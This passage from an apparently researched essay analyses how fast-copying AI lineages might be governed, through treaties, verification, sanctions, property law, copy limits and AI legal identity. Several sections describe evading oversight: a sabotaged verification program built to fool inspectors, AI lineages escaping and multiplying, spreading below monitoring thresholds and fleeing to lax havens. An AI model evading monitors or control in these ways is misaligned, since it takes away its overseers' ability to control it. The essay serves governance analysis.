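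The host country would still supply the computers and much of what the sensors recorded, so it might stage events to deceive the inspectors. Forgetful inspectors would also find it hard to connect clues from one month to the next. The larger difficulty is political. Shulman expects that the same protocols, extended to many members, could produce a global singleton, and that the same surveillance could support a permanent totalitarian state. Verification this thorough might therefore create the authority that the treaty was supposed to make unnecessary.

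### When one side is growing faster

Inspection cannot solve the commitment problem. Two powers may know everything about each other and still fail to agree, because one of them will soon be strong enough to demand better terms. Fearon argues that a declining power may start a preventive war for this reason, because it fears the peace it will have to accept later more than it fears a future attack.

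In his model, two powers divide a prize every year. The rising power would win a war now with probability p₁ and from next year onwards with probability p₂. The declining power would lose c by fighting, and it values each year's prize at a fraction δ of the previous year's. It will attack now if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

The left side of the formula measures the shift in power, and the right side reflects the cost of war. To see how sensitive the result is, suppose each year's prize is worth 1 and δ is 0.9, so that owning the whole prize forever is worth 10. Suppose also that the rising power has a 30 per cent chance of winning today and that war costs the declining power 2. Attacking now is then worth 5 to the declining power (70 per cent of 10, minus 2). The table compares this with the best peace available, in which the rising power gives up everything in the first year and then demands as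 much as its new strength allows.

| Rising power's chance of winning from next year | Best peace for the declining power | War now |
|---|---|---|
| 35 per cent | 5.05 | 5.00 |
| 40 per cent | 4.60 | 5.00 |
| 50 per cent | 3.70 | 5.00 |
| 70 per cent | 1.90 | 5.00 |

Peace can survive a shift from 30 to 35 per cent but not one from 30 to 40. A power whose population of agents doubles every month could easily cause the larger shift, even without hostile plans. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument to the race for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and concludes that pre-emptive war is a significant risk shortly before one state succeeds.

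The same model also provides the best argument for a treaty. Fearon points out that a rising power may gain by limiting or giving away the sources of its new strength, because it avoids being attacked while it is weak. For this reason, European states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains. A fast-growing AI power that wanted anything besides growth would have a similar motive to accept a limit on copying. If the limit kept the yearly shift in power small enough, neighbouring powers would have no reason to strike first.

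### Deposits and treaty bots

A treaty must still prevent the rising power from abandoning the limit once it feels safe. One solution is escrow, in which each party deposits something valuable with a third party and loses it if it cheats. Assadi cites a proposal by Jon Hovi and colleagues that countries signing environmental treaties should deposit large sums in advance, since a country that has broken its word may also refuse to pay a fine. Peace treaties could work the same way. Cryptographic escrow services that need no bank already exist, although their main users are criminals.

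A deposit deters cheating only if its size, multiplied by the chance of losing it, exceeds the gain. If cheating brings in 50 and the cheat has an even chance of getting caught, the deposit must be more than 100. Deposits could work for a dispute over emissions or a border. They would fail if successful cheating gave the winner most of the world's economy, because no party could deposit that much. Whoever held the deposits would also have to be able to keep them from the winner.

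A treaty bot is a machine that the parties to a treaty build together to enforce its terms, like Consensus-1 in the AI 2027 forecast. Assadi takes the idea from Bostrom and Shulman. Each party would have to be sure that the others had not sabotaged the bot during construction, and a programming competition suggests that this would be difficult.

In the annual Underhanded C Contest, competitors write C programs that look harmless to expert readers but secretly misbehave. The 2015 organisers worked with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a group that campaigns against weapons of mass destruction, on a scenario in which two states have agreed to disarm. A detector measures an object that one state presents as a warhead, and a program compares the result with that of a trusted reference object. To protect the weapon's design, the program reports only whether the two are similar enough. The winning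 program looked honest but changed how many bytes it analysed in an inspection, so that an object with very little fissile material would count as a warhead. With this program in use, a state could have dismantled fakes, been credited with disarming and kept its real weapons.

The contest shows that such sabotage is possible, but not that a team of determined reviewers would usually miss it. Lennart Heim, who studies AI governance, told Assadi that the trick might have failed in a programming language that lets a computer prove what a program does. But the two sides could still misunderstand what the computer had proved.

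Neural networks would be harder to check than a short C program. Some writers expect advanced AIs to cooperate almost perfectly by showing each other their code and altering themselves so that they cannot break a promise. Assadi doubts this, because an AI built like present systems may understand its own workings no better than people understand their brains. The AIs that come to dominate might redesign themselves to be more transparent so that others could trust them, but nobody knows whether this would weaken their other abilities too much.

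A treaty bot also carries a high risk of lock-in. The parties cannot reprogram it when their interests change, which makes their promises credible but prevents them from correcting a bad rule. They could give it an expiry date, but as that date approached, each party would begin to prepare for the contest that followed.

### Treaties drafted for advanced AI

Researchers have begun to write treaties of this kind, though most of them want to prevent dangerous systems from being built at all. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development and took some of its principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), provides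 a full treaty text with commentary. MIRI has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction.

The proposed agreement would start with the United States and China. It would ban anyone from using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train an AI system, and training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. The ban would apply even to training runs the size of those behind some models already in use. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

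Owners would also have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a common type of AI chip, in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performs 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly half its rated speed, the 16 would take two weeks to reach the lower threshold and four years to reach the upper one.

Better algorithms would gradually make these limits ineffective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given level of ability has fallen threefold each year. At that rate, after a little more than four years, an unmonitored training run could produce the same level of ability that had once required a run at the upper threshold. They therefore propose banning research that makes AI more capable or cheaper to train. Auditors inside high-risk organisations and interviews with researchers would help enforce the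 ban.

A technical body would monitor declared sites, while the United States and China would continue to use their own intelligence services. Whistleblowers could claim asylum. If a state suspected a secret site, it could request a challenge inspection, and the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. But the executive council would have to approve the inspection by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China. Each could therefore veto an inspection of its own territory, although a veto would arouse suspicion.

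The council could order a violator to accept more monitoring or surrender hardware, and could call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could take what the draft calls "protective actions", from computer sabotage to air strikes on data centres. The attacker would have to explain itself publicly, stop once the threat had gone and annex no territory. The other members would promise not to retaliate. If either great power broke the agreement, the other would enforce it mainly by threatening sabotage or attack.

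Scher and colleagues concede that governments do not yet have the will to sign such an agreement and that the halt might last decades. They also accept that the monitoring could help authoritarian governments, but they think the current race is more dangerous in this respect too, because a few people might end up controlling an obedient superintelligence. The council could revise the agreement, which lowers the risk of lock-in, but a long ban on research might slow the discovery of safer kinds of AI that would justify lifting the ban.

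The MIRI draft is meant to stop dangerous systems before anyone trains them, but it would leave existing models in use and does not limit copying. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if a model able to cause a catastrophe already existed, governments would also have to control how people ran it. The 2025 revision of Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) comes closer to this by proposing an international agency to oversee the computation used to train and run AI systems. Hardware would report its use directly to the agency, which could lower the cap on computation as algorithms improved. A cap on the computation used to run systems would indirectly limit the number of copies, though it would not prevent those copies from pursuing only growth.

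More than 200 prominent figures, including Nobel laureates, issued another proposal, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, at the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on prohibitions that states could verify and enforce. One of their examples was a ban on AI systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. The call leaves inspections and penalties for governments to negotiate. That ban would cover an AI that escaped and multiplied, but a state could still authorise a fast-copying lineage to outgrow its rivals.

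### What governments have agreed

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have so far agreed to much less. In September 2026 they announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of advanced AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it. China's announcement, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), describes the same two measures and mentions no limit on development.

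Before the US and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). However, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

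In Fearon's terms, this is a small step towards solving the problem of private information. It does not yet address the problem of commitment, because neither government has promised to limit anything. It could still be a beginning, since Scher and colleagues propose reaching their full agreement in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, would add shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. The two sides would not need to trust each other, as long as each could be confident that the other was also constrained.

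### Defectors who never signed

A treaty binds only those who accept it, and the greatest danger may come from someone who hasn't. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China stopped together but let everyone else continue, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. Scher and colleagues expect most other countries to join under pressure from these two powers, particularly if membership brings security and access to AI infrastructure.

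A government might also sign and then run a secret project. The draft relies heavily on intelligence agencies and informers to find such projects, but one run largely by AI agents might have very few employees who could inform on it.

An AI lineage without a state is harder still to fit into a treaty, because it has no embassy to receive complaints and may have no territory to lose. Governments would have to reach it through the owners of the computers it used. This would work in countries that enforced the treaty, but one country that refused could become a refuge. Even within member states, the MIRI draft would leave small clusters unmonitored. The limit is sixteen H100s, which have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to run DeepSeek-R1. A lineage could therefore spread across thousands of small clusters without exceeding the limit in any of them.

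### Sanctions, denial and force

If persuasion fails, the members can penalize an outsider for staying out, deny it the means to grow, or attack it. The right choice depends largely on how fast the outsider is growing.

Sanctions can succeed even if the outsider never gives in. Suppose the treaty holds its members' growth to 8.5 per cent a year while a country outside grows at 10 per cent. If sanctions cut that country's growth by 1.5 percentage points, it stops gaining on the members, and if they cut it by 2, it falls behind. By contrast, a population that doubles every month multiplies about 4,000-fold in a year, so losing a few percentage points of growth would make no difference to it. Sanctions are the least likely of these measures to start a war directly, but they take time. If the outsider gains strength meanwhile, the members become the declining power in Fearon's model and have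 a reason to attack before it is too late.

Denying an outsider AI chips and the machines that make them slows its growth. The MIRI draft and *Keep the Future Human* both rely on this approach, which is practical because very few companies can make advanced chips. But the outsider may already own a stockpile, and better algorithms would let it do more with the same hardware each year. Denial can also provoke the attack it is meant to prevent. When the United States cut off Japan's oil in 1941, Japan's leaders knew that their reserves would run down, and they went to war within months. An AI power cut off from chips might likewise attack before its position weakened, or try to seize the factories.

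Handing over chips it already has would also weaken a country in the next negotiation, because computing hardware is both the object of the dispute and a source of power. Fearon illustrates this problem with Finland in 1939. Stalin wanted some small islands to protect Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the two countries fought a war that both had wished to avoid. Gradual, reciprocal transfers of chips might help, since no single step would change the balance of power much.

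Force is the only one of these measures that could stop a determined outsider quickly. Scher and colleagues argue that explicitly threatening force makes its use less likely, because a government that knows it will lose its data centres has little reason to build them. Their proposal also commits members not to treat a justified attack as aggression. But the country under attack would not have agreed to this, and if it had nuclear weapons, members might not dare to carry out the threat.

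Preparing to use force also creates a danger. Fearon compares two states that could each win by striking first to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. The usual advice for repeated dealings, to cooperate until the other side cheats and then retaliate, does not help them because whoever is shot first cannot retaliate. In the example of the territory worth 100, suppose that the first power wins 70 per cent of the time if it attacks and 40 per cent if it is attacked. It will insist on at least 60 to keep the peace, while its rival will concede no more than 50. Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage often causes war by itself, since even the leaders of 1914 did not reason this way, but it leaves less room for settling other disputes. A treaty that encouraged its members to prepare surprise attacks on data centres could therefore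 make them less safe from one another.

An AI lineage without a state might have no army to strike back with. Shutting down its computers could be a police matter wherever the local government cooperated. The risk of war would come from a government that sheltered the lineage, perhaps because it profited from or depended on the lineage's work.

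## The case for property rights, contracts and regulation

If police can shut down a rogue lineage of agents, ordinary law may be able to control the ones that behave. Many owners run their companies purely for profit, and governments restrain them with courts, taxes and public registers without trying to change what they care about. On this view, a fast-copying agent is just another competitor that has to pay for its computers, keep its contracts and leave other people's property alone.

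### Hanson's answer to Shulman

The economist Robin Hanson defended a version of this view in *Shulman On Superorgs*, on the blog Overcoming Bias. He was answering Shulman's prediction that superorganisms, groups of copies willing to die for a shared goal, would outcompete other uploads. As Hanson reads him, Shulman argues partly that sharing goals takes almost no resources, because if a mind's values fit in a small file, a large organisation can give every member the same values.

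Hanson doubts that values can be separated so neatly from the rest of a mind. Copies that do different jobs adapt to them, and their values may change along with their skills. Finding and removing those differences could take a lot of resources. Resetting every worker to one saved state would avoid the problem but throw away what the workers had learned. There may be no way to merge several specialists into one mind, and the copy that is best on average may be much worse at each job than that job's specialist. Hanson points out that values are closely aligned within a brain or small team, but much less so within a species or nation. He accepts that organisations of uploads might be somewhat larger than today's, but sees no reason for one to cover the world.

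Hanson argues that property, contracts and trade could provide most of the gains that Shulman expected from shared values. He would use a contract to make copies accept deletion, whereas Shulman relied on loyalty. Before being copied, the upload agrees that the new copy will start with certain resources and that its life will end when it can no longer pay to live. The copy would remember having agreed. Farmers long lived on similar terms, since those who could not get enough food from their land starved. Competition would favour minds that accept such deals peacefully, but this is a much smaller change than devotion to a group.

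Even a superorganism made up of one person's copies would need property law, because another person's copies might rob or enslave its members. Once courts exist to prevent that, applying the same rules within the superorganism takes little extra effort.

Hanson's contract specifies what happens to a copy that runs out of money, but it does not limit how many copies a lineage can make, as long as the copies cover their own costs.

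### What perfect enforcement would do

If nobody could steal, cheat or break a contract, a lineage could no longer double every month by breaking into other people's computers. It would have to buy or rent them, so it could grow only as fast as its earnings allowed. If a computer costs 1,000 and the copy running on it earns 100 a year after expenses, a lineage that reinvests everything grows by 10 per cent a year. If the copy earns 1,000, the lineage doubles every year.

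Eudaemonic agents would keep everything they owned, although their share of the total would still fall. People who live on wages would have less protection. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) considers a market in which firms keep adding digital minds until wages fall to the cost of running one, which may be too little for a human to live on. Someone with shares in computing companies could live well on the dividends, but Trammell and Patel (2025) report in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that 42 per cent of Americans held no stocks in 2022, and that about a quarter have no wealth or owe more than they own.

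### Why wealth drifts to those who save

Economists have studied who ends up with the wealth when everybody respects property. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) surveys models in which traders repeatedly save part of their wealth and divide it among assets that pay off under different outcomes. In these models, if one trader saves at the highest rate and bets on each outcome in proportion to its true probability, that trader eventually owns everything.

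The reason is easiest to see with two traders, A and B. Both pay the same price for the same asset, so prices cancel out when we compare their wealth. Only their saving rates and their bets matter:

average growth of A's wealth relative to B's = ln(s_A ÷ s_B) + Σ p × ln(a ÷ b)

Here s_A and s_B are the fractions of their wealth that A and B save each round, p is the true probability of an outcome, and a and b are the fractions of their savings that A and B bet on it. The sum runs over all outcomes.

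Suppose A and B bet on a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time. A knows this and bets 60 per cent of her savings on heads and the rest on tails, while B thinks the coin is fair and splits his evenly. If they save at the same rate, A gains on B by an average of about 2 per cent a round. But if A saves 97 per cent of her wealth each round and B saves 99 per cent, his higher saving rate almost exactly offsets her advantage from knowing the odds. Spending an extra 2 per cent of one's wealth on music each round is therefore about as costly as mistaking that coin for a fair one.

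A value-shedding replicator spends nothing except on growth, so it has the highest possible saving rate. An immortal investor with no other interests would have the same advantage without copying itself. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), Blume and Easley showed that when traders can insure against every possible outcome, survival depends only on their patience and the accuracy of their beliefs. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) finds that differences in how quickly traders learn can also decide which of them survive, so an AI might have an advantage over a person who saves just as much.

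The result has exceptions. When traders cannot insure against everything, overconfident ones may push an asset's price so high that sensible ones choose to save less and then lose out. A second exception arises because people die. In the model in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity and Wealth Inequality* (2020), people with accurate beliefs die before they can profit from those beliefs, and the richest at any moment are those whose bold bets succeeded. Software need not die, so this second exception may not apply to AI agents.

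Trammell and Patel give two reasons why the most patient families do not already own everything. Extra capital is worth less when there are too few workers to use it, so saving by the rich tends to lower their returns and raise wages. Heirs also squander fortunes. Full automation would end the shortage of workers, and trusts and AI managers could stop heirs from squandering the money. They conclude that nearly everything would eventually belong to those who started out rich, saved the most, invested for long-run growth and bound their successors to do the same. This would also be a form of lock-in, because a family that spent its fortune could not earn it back by working.

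They add that a high birth rate would not help a family come to own most of the world's wealth, because each child would inherit less. The difference between saving and reproducing is smaller for AI agents, since a computer running a productive copy is an investment.

### Would a free market preserve what people value?

Governments don't usually tax investment to encourage people to enjoy their money now. Bostrom therefore considers whether individuals in a free market might strike the right balance between growth and eudaemonic life. He doubts it because of theft, drifting values and free riding, but supporters of property rights can answer each objection.

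Theft could go in both directions, but Bostrom expects growth-maximisers to gain on balance because they would be more productive. But growth-maximisers would also own property and need courts to protect it from one another. If they seized the wealth of eudaemonic owners, each would have to worry about being next. This deterrent would fail if they could agree on a law that hit only the owners who spend money on music, and a court system that enforced every law perfectly would enforce that law too.

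Copying would make such a law easy to pass. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, point out that a democracy that gives each digital mind a vote must either restrict the creation of voters or let people buy elections by making copies. A single voter that doubled every month would have more than 8 billion votes after 33 months. A democracy could instead give up equal votes, for example by making anyone who creates a copy share a vote with it, so that the whole lineage still has only one.

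An owner who fears that future generations will lose interest in art could put money into a trust that must spend it on art. The trustees would have to follow its terms even if everyone else's values drifted. But the founder's idea of art might look absurd in a thousand years, so the terms would need to be revisable, and revisions could let the drift back in. Market selection would also continue among trusts, and those that spent most slowly would end up with most of the money.

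Free riding would matter less in a rich enough world, because a few donors might be able to fund the survival of eudaemonic life by themselves. Bostrom and colleagues argue that when realizing a value takes only a tiny fraction of total resources, how generous people are matters less than whether anyone with resources cares about it at all.

Shulman and Bostrom give an extreme example in which 99.99 per cent of resources go to digital minds, which benefit from them far more efficiently than humans, and humans keep 0.01 per cent. For someone who wants the greatest total welfare, this is almost as good as giving the digital minds everything. Humans might also find it at least 90 per cent as good as owning everything, because the economy would be so large. The bargain is less attractive if the other party is a locust, an agent that only wants to consume the world and would get 99.99 per cent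 of it. Humans could still live well on the rest, but most of what Bostrom wanted to save would be gone.

Property law protects only what somebody already owns, so the fastest growers could still claim the unowned seabed, sunlight and, eventually, other planets. Governments could prevent this by assigning titles before anyone arrives, or by keeping these resources in public hands and charging rent. Trammell and Patel note that a tax on land neither slows growth nor drives the land abroad. Natural resources now earn only about 5 per cent of world income, so the tax would raise little at first. But this share would presumably rise towards 100 per cent as industry filled the available space, and the revenue could support the eudaemonic agents that the fast growers were crowding out. The tax would work only where governments could collect it, which is a serious limitation in space.

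### Limits on making copies

A guaranteed income, a popular answer to falling wages, cannot last if digital minds can be copied freely. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if the world economy grew 50- to 75-fold, 5 per cent of its output could give every human $40,000 a year. If a million digital minds qualified for the same payment and their number doubled every month, they would be as numerous as humans after 13 months, and the fund could pay each recipient only half as much. After a little over 17 months, paying everyone in full would take the world's entire output. Doubling the economy every year would delay this by less than two months.

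The scheme fails even if only a few digital minds are eager to copy themselves. Smaller payments would not solve the problem because, as Shulman and Bostrom explain, an equal payment would have to fall below what a human needs to survive. If the fund instead spent its money where it did the most good, nearly all of it would go to digital minds, since the same sum might support one of them for a year or a human for a day.

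A state that wants to guarantee an income must therefore limit copying or favour humans. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether people would accept such limits on their own reproduction. They think governments would restrict a machine that let anyone make a baby from garden waste every few minutes, so similar restrictions on digital minds need not be discriminatory. A government could allocate a quota of permits, or require anyone who makes a copy to post a bond that covers the copy's needs.

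Bostrom and colleagues suggest a similar duty to endow each new mind with enough money for a decent life. If a mind costs 1,000 a year to run and investments return 5 per cent, its creator would have to provide 20,000. While the economy grew, the state could also allow some copies without an endowment, as long as the population grew no faster.

The endowment would protect the copy from destitution and spare taxpayers the cost of supporting it, but it would do less to restrain the lineage. The money would stay within the lineage and earn a return, so the lineage would lose only the extra profit it could have made by spending the money on more copies. A quota would limit the number of copies more directly, but if agents could trade the permits, those that wanted only growth would probably outbid everyone else. The number of copies is also a poor measure of a lineage, because a digital mind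 can be much larger than a human mind or run thousands of times faster. A limit on total computing power would be harder to evade.

Trammell and Patel propose a minimum rate of spending. US foundations generally have to spend 5 per cent of their assets a year, and a government could impose a similar requirement on individuals. This would reduce a value-shedding replicator's main advantage, its high saving rate. If eudaemonic agents spend 3 per cent of their wealth each year on things they enjoy, requiring everybody to spend at least 3 per cent would remove that advantage. But officials would have to decide what counts as spending, and a replicator could report the money it invests in new copies of itself as spending on a hobby.

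The owners of AI systems might provide some restraint. Shulman notes that if an improved upload copied itself freely, pay for its work would soon fall to the cost of running it, and its developers could not recover what they had spent. They would therefore want courts to punish unlicensed copying. But uploads would be more tempting to pirate than any present software, because they would do most of the work that businesses now pay people for.

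### Giving agents a legal identity

A regulator can't apply such rules without knowing which copies belong to whom. US law already lets software make contracts without a human reviewing each one. Baker McKenzie (2026) explains that such a contract can bind a person if the software's action is legally attributable to them. But this does not help a victim if they cannot trace the agent or if it acts for nobody.

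In *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), the legal scholars Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose the "A-corp," a corporation that humans own and AIs run. A public registry would record its owners, and the government would issue a cryptographic key that would let an agent prove it belongs to the company and use the company's assets. Anyone the agents harmed could sue the company, and a court could seize its money and computing power.

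Arbel, Goldstein and Salib argue that this would give the law leverage over agents whatever their goals, because every agent needs resources to act. A locust should be especially sensitive to penalties that take resources away, since resources are all it wants. They also expect that the agent holding the key would supervise any copies it makes, because one reckless copy could cost the company its assets. Companies whose agents pursue conflicting goals would run out of money and dissolve, leaving those with stable, shared goals. But a company whose agents all want only to grow could also survive.

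Other proposals focus on identifying agents. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe an identifier that works like a licence plate. Most people dealing with an agent would learn only that it is registered, but if something went wrong, they could ask the registry to trace it to a responsible person. The system would have to keep track of agents that split, merge or clone themselves, whether they last 20 milliseconds or 20 years. Riskier activities, such as renting AI chips, could require more information. The registry would hold sensitive data, and humans might increasingly have to prove that they are not AI agents.

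Hadfield and colleagues are not convinced that agents need legal personhood. Owners might use it to escape liability by shifting the blame to an agent with few assets. *Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) proposes three tiers of registration, the highest of which would partly address this by requiring a surety bond, so that money is available to pay claims. If the required bond rose with every copy, registration would also discourage copying. Brensing (2026) favours limited personhood through a two-tier company structure, and a trial using limited companies in the EU is in preparation.

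AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* argues that governments should not rule out legal personhood for AI, because an agent may someday cause harm for which no human or company is clearly at fault. In The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, Cullen O'Keefe and his co-authors propose placing legal duties directly on AI agents without necessarily making them persons. Developers would design agents used in high-stakes work to refuse illegal orders. That might make lawful agents more reliable, but a defector could build an agent without the restriction. Kolt (2026) questions more broadly whether incentives, monitoring and enforcement would work on agents that act at great speed and scale and make decisions people cannot interpret.

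Argentina came close to testing some of these ideas. In May 2026 its government sent Congress a bill to allow companies run entirely by AI. The historian Yuval Noah Harari warned that corporate personhood would give AI a master key to economic and political systems. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib supported the idea in general but objected that the bill made companies liable for their agents without creating the registries and keys that would show whose agents had done the damage. When Federico Sturzenegger, the minister of deregulation, defended the plan in the Senate in June, Muñoz (2026) reported concerns about liability, state control, money laundering and jobs in *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*. By 19 August the government had retreated and would require such companies to name a responsible person, according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha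 atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026).

### What the law requires now

Existing AI laws address replication mainly as a safety risk. The European Union's AI Act mentions self-replication in a recital, a passage that explains the law's purpose but imposes no duties. Its binding articles require companies with the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

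California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. These include a model evading its developer's control, but only if the incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require similar plans and set a 72-hour deadline for reports.

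None of the three laws limits how many copies a company may run or how quickly its agents may accumulate wealth. A company could deliberately run a lineage that reinvested everything and would probably comply with all three laws, as long as it tested its models, published its plans and reported accidents.

### Moving somewhere laxer

A country that went further might drive the fast growers abroad. Bostrom and colleagues warn that places with laws against exploiting digital workers could lose business to places without them. The same would apply to a tax on growth or a limit on copying.

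Trammell and Patel show how high returns would speed up the move. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and one raises its tax. The investor leaves the existing factories where they are but builds all new ones in the other country. At a return of 5 per cent a year, it takes roughly a decade for the low-tax country to have twice as much of the capital as the other, but at 100 per cent it takes less than a year. Automated factories would need no local workforce, so they could go almost anywhere, including international waters. An AI agent could move even faster if another country had computers to rent.

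Governments might respond by regulating where an agent does business instead of where it runs. They could forbid banks and companies from dealing with unregistered agents, so that a lineage based in a haven would lose most of its customers. Hadfield and colleagues caution that strict limits on payments may push agents towards cryptocurrencies, which have no identity checks or way to reverse a transaction. They suggest that developers train agents to refuse such currencies without human authorisation, but this would not constrain an agent built to evade the rules.

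Exclusion from the market also works only while the market is worth more than the haven. Tax havens are vulnerable to sanctions today because their small populations keep their economies small. Full automation would remove that limit. A haven with 1 per cent of the world economy that grew 10 percentage points a year faster than the rest would catch up with it after 46 years. With a gap of 100 points, it would take less than five years. Trammell and Patel fear that a haven on that scale could threaten anyone who tried to sanction it. They place some hope in AI systems that could detect violations quickly and make threats of punishment credible, but countries that want the rules would have to agree on them while the haven was still small.

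## The case that little enforcement is needed

A haven that outgrows its neighbours is dangerous only if its size lets it take what they hold or claim what they would otherwise have claimed. Some writers think agents with good values could avoid most of this danger without a world authority, a treaty or a tax on growth. These agents could grow as fast as their fastest rivals while there was territory left to claim and enjoy their share afterwards, or they could live somewhere that nobody could profitably attack.

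### Copying a rival's strategy

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano developed the first idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The name comes from a proof in game theory, which shows, for example, that the second player in noughts and crosses has no sure way to win. An extra mark on the board never hurts the player who owns it, so if the second player had a winning method, the first player could make any opening move and then follow the same method. Both players would then win, which is impossible.

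Christiano applies similar reasoning to a world in which AI systems with alien goals control 1 per cent of resources and humans control the rest. Suppose the humans divide into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AIs. If the AIs find a strategy that would raise their share, every group can adopt it too. All hundred parties then behave alike, and because their shares add up to 100 per cent, each can expect to end with 1 per cent. Christiano credits this symmetry argument to Jessica Taylor.

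The humans wouldn't have to do the work themselves. Carlsmith gives the example of parents who hire a guard for their children. The guard does the work according to the parents' values, and the children benefit. An AI could likewise trade, build and fight for an owner who is bad at all three. The owner would be at a disadvantage if making the AI serve them reliably took extra resources or reduced its performance, which researchers call an alignment tax.

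Wei Dai objected that people may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. An AI that deferred to its owner's mistakes would then lose to one that didn't. Christiano replied that the owner could ask the AI to acquire influence and leave the owner in control of that influence, much as an investor can tell a manager to make money without choosing the companies.

People also want to spend some of their wealth now. Christiano treats this as a one-time loss. If the humans save half of their 99 per cent for the distant future and the AIs save everything, the AIs' share of long-run influence rises from 1 per cent to about 2 per cent. If the humans save only a tenth, it rises to about 9 per cent. The loss does not compound as long as the humans reinvest everything their fund earns, whereas the eudaemonic group that spent 3 percentage points of its return every year kept falling further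 behind.

Dai thought even a one-time loss could take away much of the future's value. Christiano was particularly worried that people would hand their resources to an AI with bad goals because it seemed like a good idea at the time. Limiting growth would not prevent this, because it could happen without any rival outgrowing them.

Patience also does not guarantee good values. An AI agent that has abandoned human values can still care about the distant future because it wants to consume the resources available then. In 2013 Christiano argued that those who care most about the distant future will have the most influence over it, and saw this as a reason for optimism. *Should we expect the future to be good* challenges each premise of that argument, including the premise that such people will share Christiano's values, and concludes that we should be deeply uncertain.

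### A trillionth slower

Assadi traces the space version of this argument to Shulman, who in 2012 imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start to settle an empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with rich, happy lives, and the Locusts want only to spread. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive as the Locusts, because they could expand at nearly full speed until they reached the most distant accessible galaxies, and only then spend resources on welfare.

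Both sides would send self-replicating probes, which build and launch more probes wherever they land. A probe would need an AI, star charts and a library of technical knowledge, which might together fill many exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Shulman estimates that instructions about what to do after the expansion might add one part in a billion to this data. The probe would also carry fuel, engines, a factory and shielding, so data storage would be a small part of its mass. If storage made up a thousandth of that mass, the instructions would add one part in a trillion to it.

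Shulman supposes that they would slow the probe by about the same proportion. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be 0.01 light-years behind, a distance light covers in less than four days. Differences in the distances between stars, or a few meteorite strikes, would matter far more.

So small a penalty is not decisive in our universe because the universe is expanding. More distant galaxies recede faster, so probes can reach only those within a few billion light-years. Suppose that the two civilisations start 10 light-years apart. In the direction straight away from the Locusts, the Eudaimonians have a head start of 10 light-years. At a trillionth slower, they would lose it only after 10 trillion light-years, far beyond the galaxies that probes can reach. In an endless universe that was not expanding, the Locusts could eventually get ahead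 of them in every direction, surround them and take everything beyond.

The table shows how large a penalty the Eudaimonians could bear without losing if the race covered 10 billion light-years, both sides travelled in straight lines and luck played no part.

| Speed penalty | Distance lost | Eudaimonians' share of the most distant galaxies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a trillion | 0.01 light-years | 49.95 per cent |
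| 1 in 10 billion | 1 light-year | 45 per cent |
| 1 in 2 billion | 5 light-years | 25 per cent |
| 1 in a billion | 10 light-years | none |

Shulman's estimate therefore leaves a thousandfold margin, and civilisations that started further apart would have a proportionally larger one. But the argument works only if the Eudaimonians send information. If they insisted on sending living people with the first probes, they could lose almost everything because of the extra mass.

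### Burning galaxies, but not the last ones

Carlsmith's locust would burn galaxies for a 1 per cent gain in speed. If the Eudaimonians refused to do the same, they would fall behind by 10 million times the largest penalty in the table. Shulman answers that they would burn resources too, at first, wherever the extra speed increased the total resources they could eventually turn into worthwhile lives. As the universe filled up, they would gain less from extra speed. They would have no reason to burn the last places they settled, because there would be nowhere further to go.

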